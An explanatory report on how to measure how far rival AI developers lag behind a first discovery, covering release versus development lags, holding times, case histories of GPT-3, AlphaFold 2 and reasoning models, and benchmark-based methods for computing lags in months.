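# How long AI developers stay ahead: measuring the time from a first discovery to a rival's match

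## What the lag is and which dates it runs between

When one developer of artificial intelligence finds a new way to train models, or builds a model with a new ability, other developers usually do the same later. This happened after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in 2020, and again after the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in 2024. The lag is the time between the first developer's success and a rival's match. People mean this interval when they call a laboratory six months ahead or a country a year behind. The practical question is how long it takes a rival to match an important discovery.

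A company with a long lead can use part of it for safety testing, but one whose rival is three weeks behind will feel that every week of testing puts its lead at risk. Governments face a larger version of the same choice. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a country that leads in AI and then stops, while a follower carries on at full speed. In the baseline scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower advances partly by absorbing what the leader already knows, and has less left to absorb as it gets closer. Gan took both numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements, and worked backwards from them to calculate that 81% of the follower's initial progress would have to come from the leader.

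Putting measured numbers into such a scenario requires knowing when each side first had the capability. Outsiders mostly know when each side first showed it in public, which can be months later. This delay causes much of the difficulty in measuring the lag.

### Five dates

A developer's path from discovery to product has four dates on it, and its rival supplies a fifth.

The earliest date is that of the first working result, when an experiment succeeds or a newly trained model reaches the level in question, whether or not anyone outside the company hears of it. Even with full access to the records, someone would have to decide what counts as working. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Buck and Anders count about seven months to that release from the end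 of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The interval would be longer if counted from a smaller trial that convinced the staff the full-sized model would succeed, and shorter if counted from the first serious evaluation.

The next date is first internal use, when staff start using the model for work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model as one that does research, engineering, evaluation or data generation that shapes the developer's own systems, even if customers can use the same model. Other writers reserve the term for models that only the developer can access. The task-based definition is better for fixing a date, because a model starts a task on a particular day but is unreleased for the whole period before its release.

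The next two dates are publication or announcement (a paper, a blog post, a table of test results) and public release, when outsiders can use the thing. They often fall on the same day, but not always. Anthropic used an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026 and announced the model on April 7, six weeks later (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Only a small set of cybersecurity partners got access. Anthropic did not plan a general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in software. Mythos Preview therefore has dates for internal use and announcement but no public release date. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for an even more closed case, in which a company only ever uses a model in-house and never makes it available to the public.

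The fifth date is the rival's match, which ends the lag. A match is usually defined by a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking them. *How far behind are open models?* compares open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. For most benchmarks, it sets a threshold at every five percentage points and measures the time between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open model to do so. Other comparisons define a match as reaching the frontier, the best capability that any model has shown by a given date.

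Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the most capable closed models by an average of four months. This gap is a *release lag*, the time from one developer's first public release or publication to a rival's release of something that matches it. A *development lag* runs from one developer's first working result, public or not, to a rival's. The *holding time* is how long a developer has a working result before publishing or releasing it.

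### Knowing how, and scoring as well

"Has it too" can mean that a rival has the method or that it has the capability. A rival has the method if its researchers know how to carry it out and can show a working version. It has the capability if its model scores equally well, by whatever method. A rival can have one well before the other.

Through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a developer can easily gain much of the stronger model's capability while learning little about the method behind it. Fortune (2025) explained the technique while OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had used it to help train its reasoning model. Buck and Anders think open-weight models probably owe a good deal to distillation, and conclude that the gap in scores understates how far behind these models' developers are in algorithms.

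A developer can also match a rival's score by spending more on computing power. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that some developers need up to 61 times as much computing power as others to reach a given capability. A developer that lacks the efficient method can therefore sometimes make up for it with a much larger training run, and benchmark scores alone would not distinguish it from a developer that has the method.

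The reverse happens when a laboratory understands a method but lacks the chips to use it at full size. The same study attributes advances at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of close to 5,000, while the algorithmic improvements that developers share raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5. If that is roughly right, a follower could know everything in the published literature and still score well below the leader. Its lag in method would be near zero, but its lag in capability might be long. The capability date matters more for tracking the spread of a dangerous skill, and the method date matters more for judging whether a secret has got out, so a figure such as "six months behind" is not enough for either purpose unless it is clear which lag it measures.

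### From release dates to discovery dates

Call the two developers A and B, with A the first to go public. Write D for the date of a developer's first working result, P for the date of its first publication or release, and h for its holding time. By definition h = P − D, so D = P − h. The development lag is the difference between the two D's. Put P − h in place of each D and rearrange:

D_B − D_A = (P_B − h_B) − (P_A − h_A) = (P_B − P_A) + (h_A − h_B)

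The development lag equals the release lag plus the time A held its result before release, minus the time B held its own. If both held their results equally long, the release dates give the right lag even though outsiders don't know either D. Secrecy therefore distorts the estimate only when one developer holds its result longer than the other.

The rows below are an example with invented numbers. In every row, A goes public in month 10 and B in month 16, so an outsider sees a release lag of six months.

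| Case | A's holding time | B's holding time | A's first result | B's first result | Development lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal holding times | 3 months | 3 months | month 7 | month 13 | 6 months |
| A holds much longer | 9 months | 2 months | month 1 | month 14 | 13 months |
| Both hold for long | 9 months | 8 months | month 1 | month 8 | 7 months |
| B holds much longer | 1 month | 10 months | month 9 | month 6 | −3 months |

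In the last row, the minus sign means that B made the discovery three months before A. B published after A, so release dates alone would put B six months behind.

Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more data. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the rule by then. Their account doesn't establish who discovered it first, but it does mean that the publication date doesn't show when the other two companies had it.

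The size of the correction varies with the holding time, which was six or seven months for GPT-4, depending on when one starts counting. Companies have since tended to release models faster, as both Buck and Anders and Delaney and colleagues note, but the newer figures are less certain. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues could cite only the three weeks of access that the outside evaluator METR had before launch, and they add that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Mythos Preview was in internal use for six weeks before its announcement, and it must have been working before that use began.

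If holding times can lie anywhere between one month and seven, the correction could be as much as six months in either direction. A single pair of models with a release lag of four months (Epoch AI's average) could then have a development lag anywhere from minus two months to ten. Averaging over many pairs helps if the holding times vary at random, but not if leaders as a group hold for longer than followers. Buck and Anders suggest that they might, because a company that is confident of being well ahead feels less pressure to release. In that case, release lags would underestimate development lags.

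Changes in holding time can also look like changes in how far B is behind A. Suppose B always gets its first working results eight months after A and always holds them for one month. If A also holds its results for one month, the release lag is eight months. If A starts holding them for seven months, the release lag drops to two. B would seem to be catching up fast, although the only change is that A waits longer to publish.

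There is some reason to expect this shift. Among the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 gave a clear answer on whether laboratories would release models capable of doing AI research. Half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the answers are opinions about the future. One interviewee described a company keeping its best model internal and selling cheaper models distilled from it. P would then be the release date of a lesser product, and a rival that matched that product would still be behind the company's internal model.

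Outsiders seldom know D, mainly because of commercial secrecy, and insiders may be no better informed about their competitors. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew its method for training reasoning models.

### Whether the announcement helped

A's announcement fixes a date and also gives B information, so B's match can be independent of the announcement only if B had its working result beforehand (D_B earlier than P_A). Since D_B = P_B − h_B, B must have held its result for longer than the release lag. B passes this test in the last two rows of the table, with results in months 8 and 6, before A went public in month 10. In the third row, B's result did not depend on the announcement even though B was seven months behind A.

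Passing the test doesn't prove that B worked alone. Both developers may have built on the same earlier papers, and B may have heard about A's work before A announced it. Buck and Anders find some companies pretty good at tracking rumours about their competitors. If A hints publicly at its work some months before publishing, the date of the hint is the one to compare with D_B.

When B's result comes after the announcement, B may have read the method in A's paper, distilled A's model, or learned only that the result is possible. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that even this last piece of knowledge was a very large help. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, he wrote that a scientist who attacks a problem that he knows to have an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, and Wiener offers no calculation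 for it. His example was the atomic bomb. He thought the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb could be built at all, and once that was known, he expected others anywhere in the world to manage it within a few years.

Bostrom (2011) makes the same point in *Information Hazards*, though without a number. He says that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. He adds that drawing attention to an idea can matter even when it is already in the open literature, because someone with countless avenues to try learns which one to take. This fits AI research rather well, since a laboratory may have a dozen half-tested ideas and can learn from a rival's announcement which of them deserves computing power.

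Most release lags therefore describe rivals who had a hint. A developer that plans to keep a discovery secret would want to know how long a rival takes without one. That probably takes longer, but nobody can work out how much longer from release dates. During the Second World War, three military projects needed the solution to the same integral equation, which Wiener had helped to solve. Secrecy kept the projects apart, so it took the equivalent of three independent discoveries for all of them to get the result. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more, even though the projects were on the same side.

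## Case histories: GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and reasoning models

A case history follows one discovery from its first developer to the rivals who matched it, and collects as many of the five dates as possible. It produces few numbers, but unlike a table of benchmark scores, it can compare the dates of a rumour, a training run and a release for the same pair of developers. Three cases have good enough dates: the language model GPT-3, DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold 2, and the reasoning models that came after OpenAI's o1.

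### GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in late May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI kept them to itself and let outsiders use GPT-3 only through an online interface. Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, trace what other developers did next. He spent about 500 hours on them, using public documents and exchanges with some 30 experts, more than half of whom had experience building large language models.

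Cottier studied nine models in depth, including GPT-3. Seven met his definition of "GPT-3-like", which is a dense neural network (one that uses all its parameters on every input) trained to predict text one piece at a time using at least 10^23 arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about three times that many. Since the definition covers only a model's design and size, he had to judge separately whether each model was better or worse than GPT-3, and he was about 80% confident in those judgements. The other two models did not meet the definition. One of them, GPT-NeoX-20B, was of interest because its makers, the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had set out to copy GPT-3.

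Cottier dated each model to the month when its training finished, regardless of when its developer announced it. This is unusual and very useful, but it depended on what developers happened to write down. DeepMind published its paper on the model Gopher in December 2021, but it dated the model to December 2020 in a form at the back and mentioned elsewhere 920 hours of training in November and December 2020. For some other models, Cottier could only guess the date to within several months.

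His two main results are that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and that the first successful replication of GPT-3 came 23 months after the paper, when Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B was also the first equally good model whose parameters outsiders could get.

The seven months run from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training, so they are neither a release lag nor a development lag. The release lag, from paper to paper, was about 18 months. The development lag runs from the end of GPT-3's training to the end of Gopher's. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing, which would make the development lag 14 months. The second row below gives the same calculations for OPT-175B, which Meta finished training in January 2022.

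| Follower | GPT-3's paper to the follower's trained model | Release lag (paper to paper) | Development lag (trained model to trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 7 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 20 months | 23 months | 27 months |

Most of these dates are known only to the month, so any figure could be off by a month, and the last column also depends on the guess about October 2019. Even so, the corrections for DeepMind and Meta clearly go in opposite directions. DeepMind held Gopher for a year before publishing, longer than OpenAI had held GPT-3, so the release lag overstates how far behind DeepMind was. Meta published within about four months, so its release lag understates the gap. Cottier estimates in the Rethink Priorities study that OpenAI could have had its paper ready four months sooner and DeepMind nine months sooner, and he thinks both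 waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

Other events between the seven-month and 23-month marks could reasonably count as a match. The South Korean company Naver announced HyperClova in May 2021, twelve months after GPT-3, and Cottier gave even odds that it was at least as powerful. In August 2021 the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, which Cottier rated about equal to GPT-3, and offered it through an online interface. A customer who wanted a second supplier therefore waited 14 or 15 months, somewhat less than a researcher who wanted the model's parameters.

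The 23-month figure is also less reliable than it looks. Cottier counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture as the original and its scores differed by no more than 2%, a threshold he calls somewhat arbitrary. OPT-175B barely qualified, scoring about 2% worse on average across the 14 benchmarks that both developers had used. People who worked with it complained that it was much worse than GPT-3 in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note acknowledging that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall, and in a discussion of the study he wrote that he probably would not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again.

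If OPT-175B doesn't count, the 23 months are a minimum. Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B in August 2022, and Cottier thought it was probably better than GPT-3, but researchers had to apply for the parameters, as they did for OPT-175B. In mid-November 2022 he was 90% confident that nobody had yet released a clearly better model for anyone to download. By that standard, rivals had still not matched GPT-3 after more than 29 months.

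Cottier found that the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was the cost of computing power, followed by the shortage of engineers who could keep such a large training run going. Most followers were not held up by a lack of ideas, because OpenAI had described its method. He estimated that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, or $49 million and $6 million with experiments and failed attempts included. Much of the saving came from newer chips. A developer that waited two years could therefore train a comparable model for roughly a seventh of the price, and some of the lag may be the time it took for the price to fall to what a follower would pay.

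DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked the conviction that a model like GPT-3 would be useful and that making it bigger would predictably make it better. DeepMind was already building larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out, but Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google paid less attention and needed about 18 months to train PaLM, its first model that was clearly better than GPT-3. A former Google engineer told Cottier that the company plainly had the resources to make an equivalent before OpenAI did, but she was not sure it would have been a priority.

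Rethink Priorities lists publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important factor in speeding followers up, ahead of donated computing power and free software. Excitement rose sharply some time after the paper came out, when people began to post examples of what they had done with the model. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and at Google by six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. If so, DeepMind would have needed about 13 months without that knowledge instead of seven, with a range of eight to 25 months based on his interval. This is one of the few attempts to estimate how much an announcement helps followers, and it rests on a trend in computing power and the recollections of three researchers.

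### EleutherAI and the willingness to copy

EleutherAI may have been able to copy GPT-3 sooner but chosen not to. If so, the 23-month lag measures willingness to copy the model as well as the difficulty of doing so.

EleutherAI began in July 2020, only weeks after the GPT-3 paper, to make a public replication of the model (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, *EleutherAI*, 2022). Most of its first members were software engineers and hobbyists. But they worked unpaid, and people who had been keen at the start of a project could later leave it or deliver their part late.

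According to EleutherAI's own history of the project, the group wanted more computing power and couldn't get it. A worldwide chip shortage stopped progress in 2021 while the cloud company CoreWeave was still building the training cluster. Once the cluster was ready, the volunteers spent two weeks getting its network to work properly. Then the training run crashed more than once because someone had forgotten to clear the storage. They finished GPT-NeoX-20B in late January 2022 and released it on February 9. It had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and performed clearly worse.

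Sid Black, who did the largest share of the work, told Cottier there was perhaps a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the skill to match GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this overconfident, but he put the chance that the team would have matched GPT-3 by February 2022, if it had had enough computing power from the start, at more than 20%. The team was short of chips in either case, and nobody in it was holding back.

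The objection fits the end of 2022 better. By then DeepMind had published its Chinchilla rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data, and Cottier calculated that a model of about 15 billion parameters, trained on more text than GPT-3, could match it with roughly a third of the computing power. He judged that EleutherAI could train such a model if it could gather enough text. But EleutherAI had lost several of its leaders to other employers, and other groups had released models as large as GPT-3. The remaining members decided that researchers no longer depended on them for access to large models, and turned to studying how models work. Any delay measured from that point on would reflect the group's priorities rather than its ability.

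Meta is a more telling example. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days from its start to a trained model, including 33 days of training. Counting back from January 2022 puts the start in about October 2021, so roughly 17 months of the 23-month release lag passed before the project began. This doesn't show that Meta could have matched GPT-3 in 78 days at any time, because the work would have been slower and more expensive in 2020, with older chips and less free software.

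### AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape from the sequence of the chain. DeepMind unveiled it at the end of November 2020, when it won CASP14, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses what followed as an example of rivals rebuilding a breakthrough from limited public information. Within seven months, a small academic team at the University of Washington came close to matching AlphaFold 2 with a program called RoseTTAFold. The team posted a first version of its paper in mid-June 2021, and the journal version came out on July 15, seven and a half months after the contest.

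By then the team knew the outline of DeepMind's method. AlphaFold 2 started from the aligned sequences of related proteins and predicted a three-dimensional structure with a single trained system. It used attention, a technique by which a network learns which parts of its input are relevant to which others. Its last stage was designed so that rotating the molecule rotated the predicted structure in the same way. DeepMind had not yet disclosed the detailed architecture, the formulas that scored the network's errors during training, or the training techniques that made the system work so well. It published those on July 15, the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper.

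TM-score measures how well a predicted protein shape overlays the real one. On the proteins from the contest, RoseTTAFold averaged 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 averaged 90.2%, though Epoch AI read both figures off a chart. RoseTTAFold was about twice as far from a perfect score. It may also have used about half as much computing power in training, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

Seven months is a fair figure for producing a working version of the broad method, but the Washington team had not matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy when DeepMind published the details. After that, nobody was working from the outline alone, so there is no way to know how long the last ten points would have taken without the paper. The Washington group had also come second in the contest, so seven months is the time taken by the nearest rival, which had a strong program of its own. A newcomer would presumably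 have needed longer.

### Reasoning models

The reasoning models have more possible starting dates. On November 22, 2023, just after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, Reuters reported that some of the company's researchers had written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Unnamed sources described a model that could solve mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on reasoning in a project code-named Strawberry, formerly called Q*.

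OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, along with test scores for it and for the finished o1, which followed on December 5. It trained both by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that lead to right answers. OpenAI described this method only in general terms and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals therefore learned on September 12 that the approach worked and roughly what it was, much as the Washington team had known the outline of AlphaFold 2.

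DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on November 20, and the Chinese company Alibaba followed a week later with QwQ-32B-Preview. Google released its first reasoning model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, on December 19. DeepSeek released the finished R1 on January 20, 2025, with its parameters and a paper on the method, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24. The lags in the table, in months, come from these dates.

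| Rival's model | Date | From the Q* reports (November 22, 2023) | From o1-preview (September 12, 2024) | From the finished o1 (December 5, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's preview | November 20, 2024 | 12.0 | 2.3 | earlier |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 12.2 | 2.5 | earlier |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 12.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 14.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 |
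| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 15.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

DeepSeek-R1's lag behind OpenAI can be correctly calculated as 1.5, 4.3 or 14 months, depending on the starting point. The 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1 is the release lag. The 1.5-month figure understates DeepSeek's lag, because OpenAI had already published scores for the finished o1 in September.

The 14 months are harder to classify because they run from an early sign that OpenAI had something working to a DeepSeek release, which mixes a development date with a release date. DeepSeek must have had a working model by the day of its preview, so the interval from the Q* reports to that model is at most 12 months. The start date is less certain. OpenAI must have had its result before reporters heard of it, which would make the development lag longer. But a model that could do grade-school mathematics in 2023 may have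 been a long way from o1. If the method counts as working only once it could handle competition problems, the lag would start in 2024, perhaps only a few months before o1's release.

#### What counts as matching o1

If showing a working reasoning model of any quality counts as matching the method, DeepSeek did it in 2.3 months. The timing is less clear when judged by test scores. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, OpenAI reported that o1-preview got 44.6% of the questions right. DeepSeek claimed to have reached that level with its November preview, and R1, released four months after o1-preview, scored 79.8%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, slightly below o1-preview's 73.3%.

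The rule for recording a match can hide a difference of this size. Thresholds set every five percentage points, as in the earlier comparison of open and closed models, would put both models above 70% and record a match in January 2025. A rule that required the follower to equal the leader's score would not have recorded one then. The mathematics score is also probably the easier one to raise with this kind of training, because a computer can check the answers to competition problems and the model can practise on huge numbers of them.

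Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first model Anthropic released with an extended reasoning mode, but Anthropic may have matched o1 well before that release. Epoch AI repeats a word-of-mouth report, which it calls believable, that Anthropic rebuilt the method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement. If so, Anthropic held its result for about five months, which accounts for nearly all of its 5.4-month release lag. The development lag would then be the time OpenAI held o1 before September 12, plus two weeks. That is about ten months if Q* was the first working result, and could be three months or less if the first result came in the summer of 2024.

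#### What the rivals knew

About ten months passed between the Q* reports and o1-preview, and none of these rivals released a reasoning model in that time. Then all five models in the table arrived within five and a half months. Epoch AI compares such bursts to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory has succeeded, the others see that they can too and work hard to catch up. The dates fit that account fairly well, and they suggest that a convincing demonstration helps rivals much more than a vague rumour does. But everyone's underlying language models may also have become good enough for this kind of training at about the same time, and the dates can't rule that out.

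DeepSeek had already published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used to train R1, in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. After R1's release, Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. He must have meant that DeepSeek worked them out without seeing OpenAI's recipe. That doesn't settle whether DeepSeek had a working result before o1-preview, which would be true only if it had held back its own preview for at least ten weeks.

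Buck reports second-hand that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already had the method. This is consistent with the story that Anthropic rebuilt it in two weeks, since Anthropic would not have needed to rebuild a method it already had. If both stories are right, OpenAI had a longer lead than it realised, and may have shortened it by releasing o1 sooner than it needed to. But both stories are hearsay, and they may not be independent, because staff at these companies talk to one another.

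The method itself also helped rivals match o1 faster than they had matched GPT-3. Matching GPT-3 meant completing an entire, very large training run, whereas a reasoning model adds a new stage of training to a language model the developer already has. Epoch AI assumes that a fresh training run takes about three months, and notes that several laboratories followed o1 using several times less computing power. DeepSeek released its preview less than three months after o1, which would have been very hard if it had also needed to train a new base model.

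### What can be learned from famous cases

These histories are useful because a researcher can ask the people involved what delayed them. This let Rethink Priorities break EleutherAI's delay into parts. Cottier's best guesses are that the volunteers saved about a month by using the settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3, but lost two months because there was no free training software and four weeks because there was no ready-made collection of text. The lack of software delayed Meta by only about two weeks, probably because Meta had more resources and talent. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but a developer can use them, unlike a list of release dates, to judge which of its secrets would slow down which rival.

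These cases don't show how long a typical lag is, because nobody picked them at random. GPT-3 attracted a 500-hour study partly because it was a surprise. Cottier estimates that it came about 11 months earlier than the field would have expected, and a result so far ahead of the trend should take longer to match than an ordinary one. R1, by contrast, became famous because a follower with far less computing power had caught up so quickly. Discoveries that nobody has matched, or that a developer has never disclosed, don't become case histories.

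Cottier warned that he was generalising from a handful of cases in one narrow field, and he thought DeepMind's seven months unusually fast for so large a jump. Image generators, which a reader asked him about, were a very different case from GPT-3. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and by August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a rival of broadly similar ability from a much smaller company. Cottier's rough explanation was that Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's training computation and ran on chips up to six times as efficient, which made it some 36 times cheaper to train.

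One well-known case shows a lag of four months and another a lag of two years, but averaging such cases would mostly reflect which stories people chose to write down. Estimating a typical lag requires many pairs of models, chosen by a rule set before anyone looks at the gaps.

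## How a lag in months is computed from test scores

The lag is the time between the release of a leader's model and the release of a follower's model that scores equally well. Scores hardly ever match exactly, because developers release models weeks or months apart and the scores jump each time. The analyst therefore has to decide which earlier model counts as equal, or estimate when the leader would have passed the follower's score. Different methods can give lags several months apart for the same model.

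### Thresholds, brackets and trend lines

The simplest method uses fixed score levels. The lag at each level is the number of months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. A much better model may pass several levels on the same day, and those crossings are really one observation, so any one benchmark can yield few data points. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* draws such a timeline for the benchmark WeirdML, with a warning that it extrapolates from very little data.

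*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the gap at the follower's own score instead of at fixed levels. If an open-weight model comes out on date D with score S, and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least S, the gap is D − T. Only open-weight models that beat every earlier open-weight model count, which left 23 out of 324 in June 2026. One of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier.

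The closed model that sets T is usually a little better than the follower, so closed developers might have been able to reach the follower's exact score sooner. D − T is therefore the shortest lag that fits the scores. The longest comes from the closed record-holder just below the follower. Write L and T_L for that model's score and date, and U and T_U for those of the record-holder just above. The lag then lies in a bracket between D − T_U and D − T_L. If the leader improved steadily between the two releases, it passed the follower's score S at

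T = T_L + (T_U − T_L) × (S − L) / (U − L)

and the interpolated lag is D − T with this value of T. The bracket is as wide as the time between the leader's two releases. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with their closed neighbours on 70 narrow cybersecurity tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro landed between GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November, so its bracket is more than three months wide.

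A third method fits a line or curve through each group's record models and measures the horizontal distance between the two fits. This uses every record model, so the result depends less on the timing of any one release. It also shows whether the gap is growing. But the analyst must choose the shape of the curve, and a smooth curve can hide a sudden change of pace.

If the leader's score rises at a steady rate, dividing a rival's gap in points by the leader's monthly gain gives the lag in months. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points behind. At that rate, the gap equals 6.9 months, but Epoch AI put the lag for the same period at four months.

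Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's generous definition of a match. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model so far and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. The open-weight model counts as a match if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. If a match required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag would be six months.

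### One scale for different tests

All these methods need comparable scores, but nobody runs every model on every benchmark, and older tests become too easy to separate the best models. The usual solution is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses its simplest version:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of a question, and p is the probability that the model answers it correctly. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so raising θ by about 1.1 triples the odds on every question. CAISI rescales θ so that this increase equals 200 points.

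An invented example shows how the formula can compare two models that never took the same test. Suppose all the questions within a test are equally hard. Model A gets 50% on test X, so its ability equals the difficulty of X, and we can set both to zero. Model B gets 73% on X, so its ability is 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. B also takes a harder test, Y, and gets 50%, so the difficulty of Y is 1. Model C takes only Y and gets 73%, so its ability is 2. The formula predicts that C would get 88% on X and that A would get 27% on Y.

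A computer finds all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the results. CAISI did this for 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every θ and δ would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The ECI uses a model's score on a whole benchmark and gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score. Epoch AI refits everything when new results arrive, so a model's ECI score can change slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

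The formula also gives each model only one number for ability. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a number somewhere in between, and its lag in either subject may be quite different from the lag computed from that number.

### Looking backward and forward

The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. If the follower is v points behind and both scores rise in a straight line, by a points a year for the leader and b for the follower, the backward-looking gap is v/a years and the forward-looking gap is v/b years. For example, if the follower is 8 points behind and the leader gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking gap is 6.9 months. If the follower gains 10 points a year, the forward-looking gap is 9.6 months.

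Policymakers usually want the forward-looking gap, but it is a forecast because b describes progress the follower hasn't made yet. Computing the backward-looking gap requires only existing models.

With threshold data, an analyst must also decide how to date each gap. DeepSeek-R1 passed some levels 4.3 months after o1-preview, and an analyst could date that gap to September 2024, when it opened, or to January 2025, when it closed. The choice matters because some gaps are still open and so have no closing date. Statisticians call these gaps censored, meaning that their final length is unknown but is at least the time that has passed so far.

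Suppose closed models pass one new level a month, and open-weight models match half of these levels after four months and the other half after twelve. The average lag is eight months. But if an analyst averages only the lags for levels that closed models released in the past year were first to pass, and that open-weight models have already matched, the result will be four months, because the levels that take twelve months to match haven't been matched yet. Open-weight models will therefore seem to have caught up suddenly.

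Dating each gap by the open-weight model's release avoids this. Over the past year, equal numbers of open-weight models closed four-month and twelve-month gaps, so the average gap is eight months. This backward-looking average can be compared fairly with those of earlier years. But a follower that stops releasing models adds no new data points, even though it falls further behind every day. Epoch AI's day-by-day average includes that waiting time.

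### Lucky scores and untested models

The first model to pass a threshold often got a slightly lucky score. On a 100-question test, a closed model that would get 45% right in the long run has about an 18% chance of scoring 50% or more on a single run. If testers run five such models once each, the chance that at least one scores 50% or more is about 64%. When testers try more closed models than open-weight ones, luck tends to make closed models appear to reach the threshold earlier than they should, which makes the lag look too long.

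The Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard tests, on which models from 2023 score so low that their order is partly noise. A simple search for record-holders picked Solar Mini as the best open-weight model of early 2024, but yaroslavvb removed it because stronger ones were already available.

The lag looks too short if nobody tested the closed model that would have passed a threshold first, because the count of months starts late. If the untested model is an open-weight one, the count ends late and the lag looks too long. An analyst can drop a threshold when an untested model would probably have passed it first, but doing so means judging what that model would have scored. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short, partly because leading companies don't always release their most capable models.

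### Kimi K3 in July 2026

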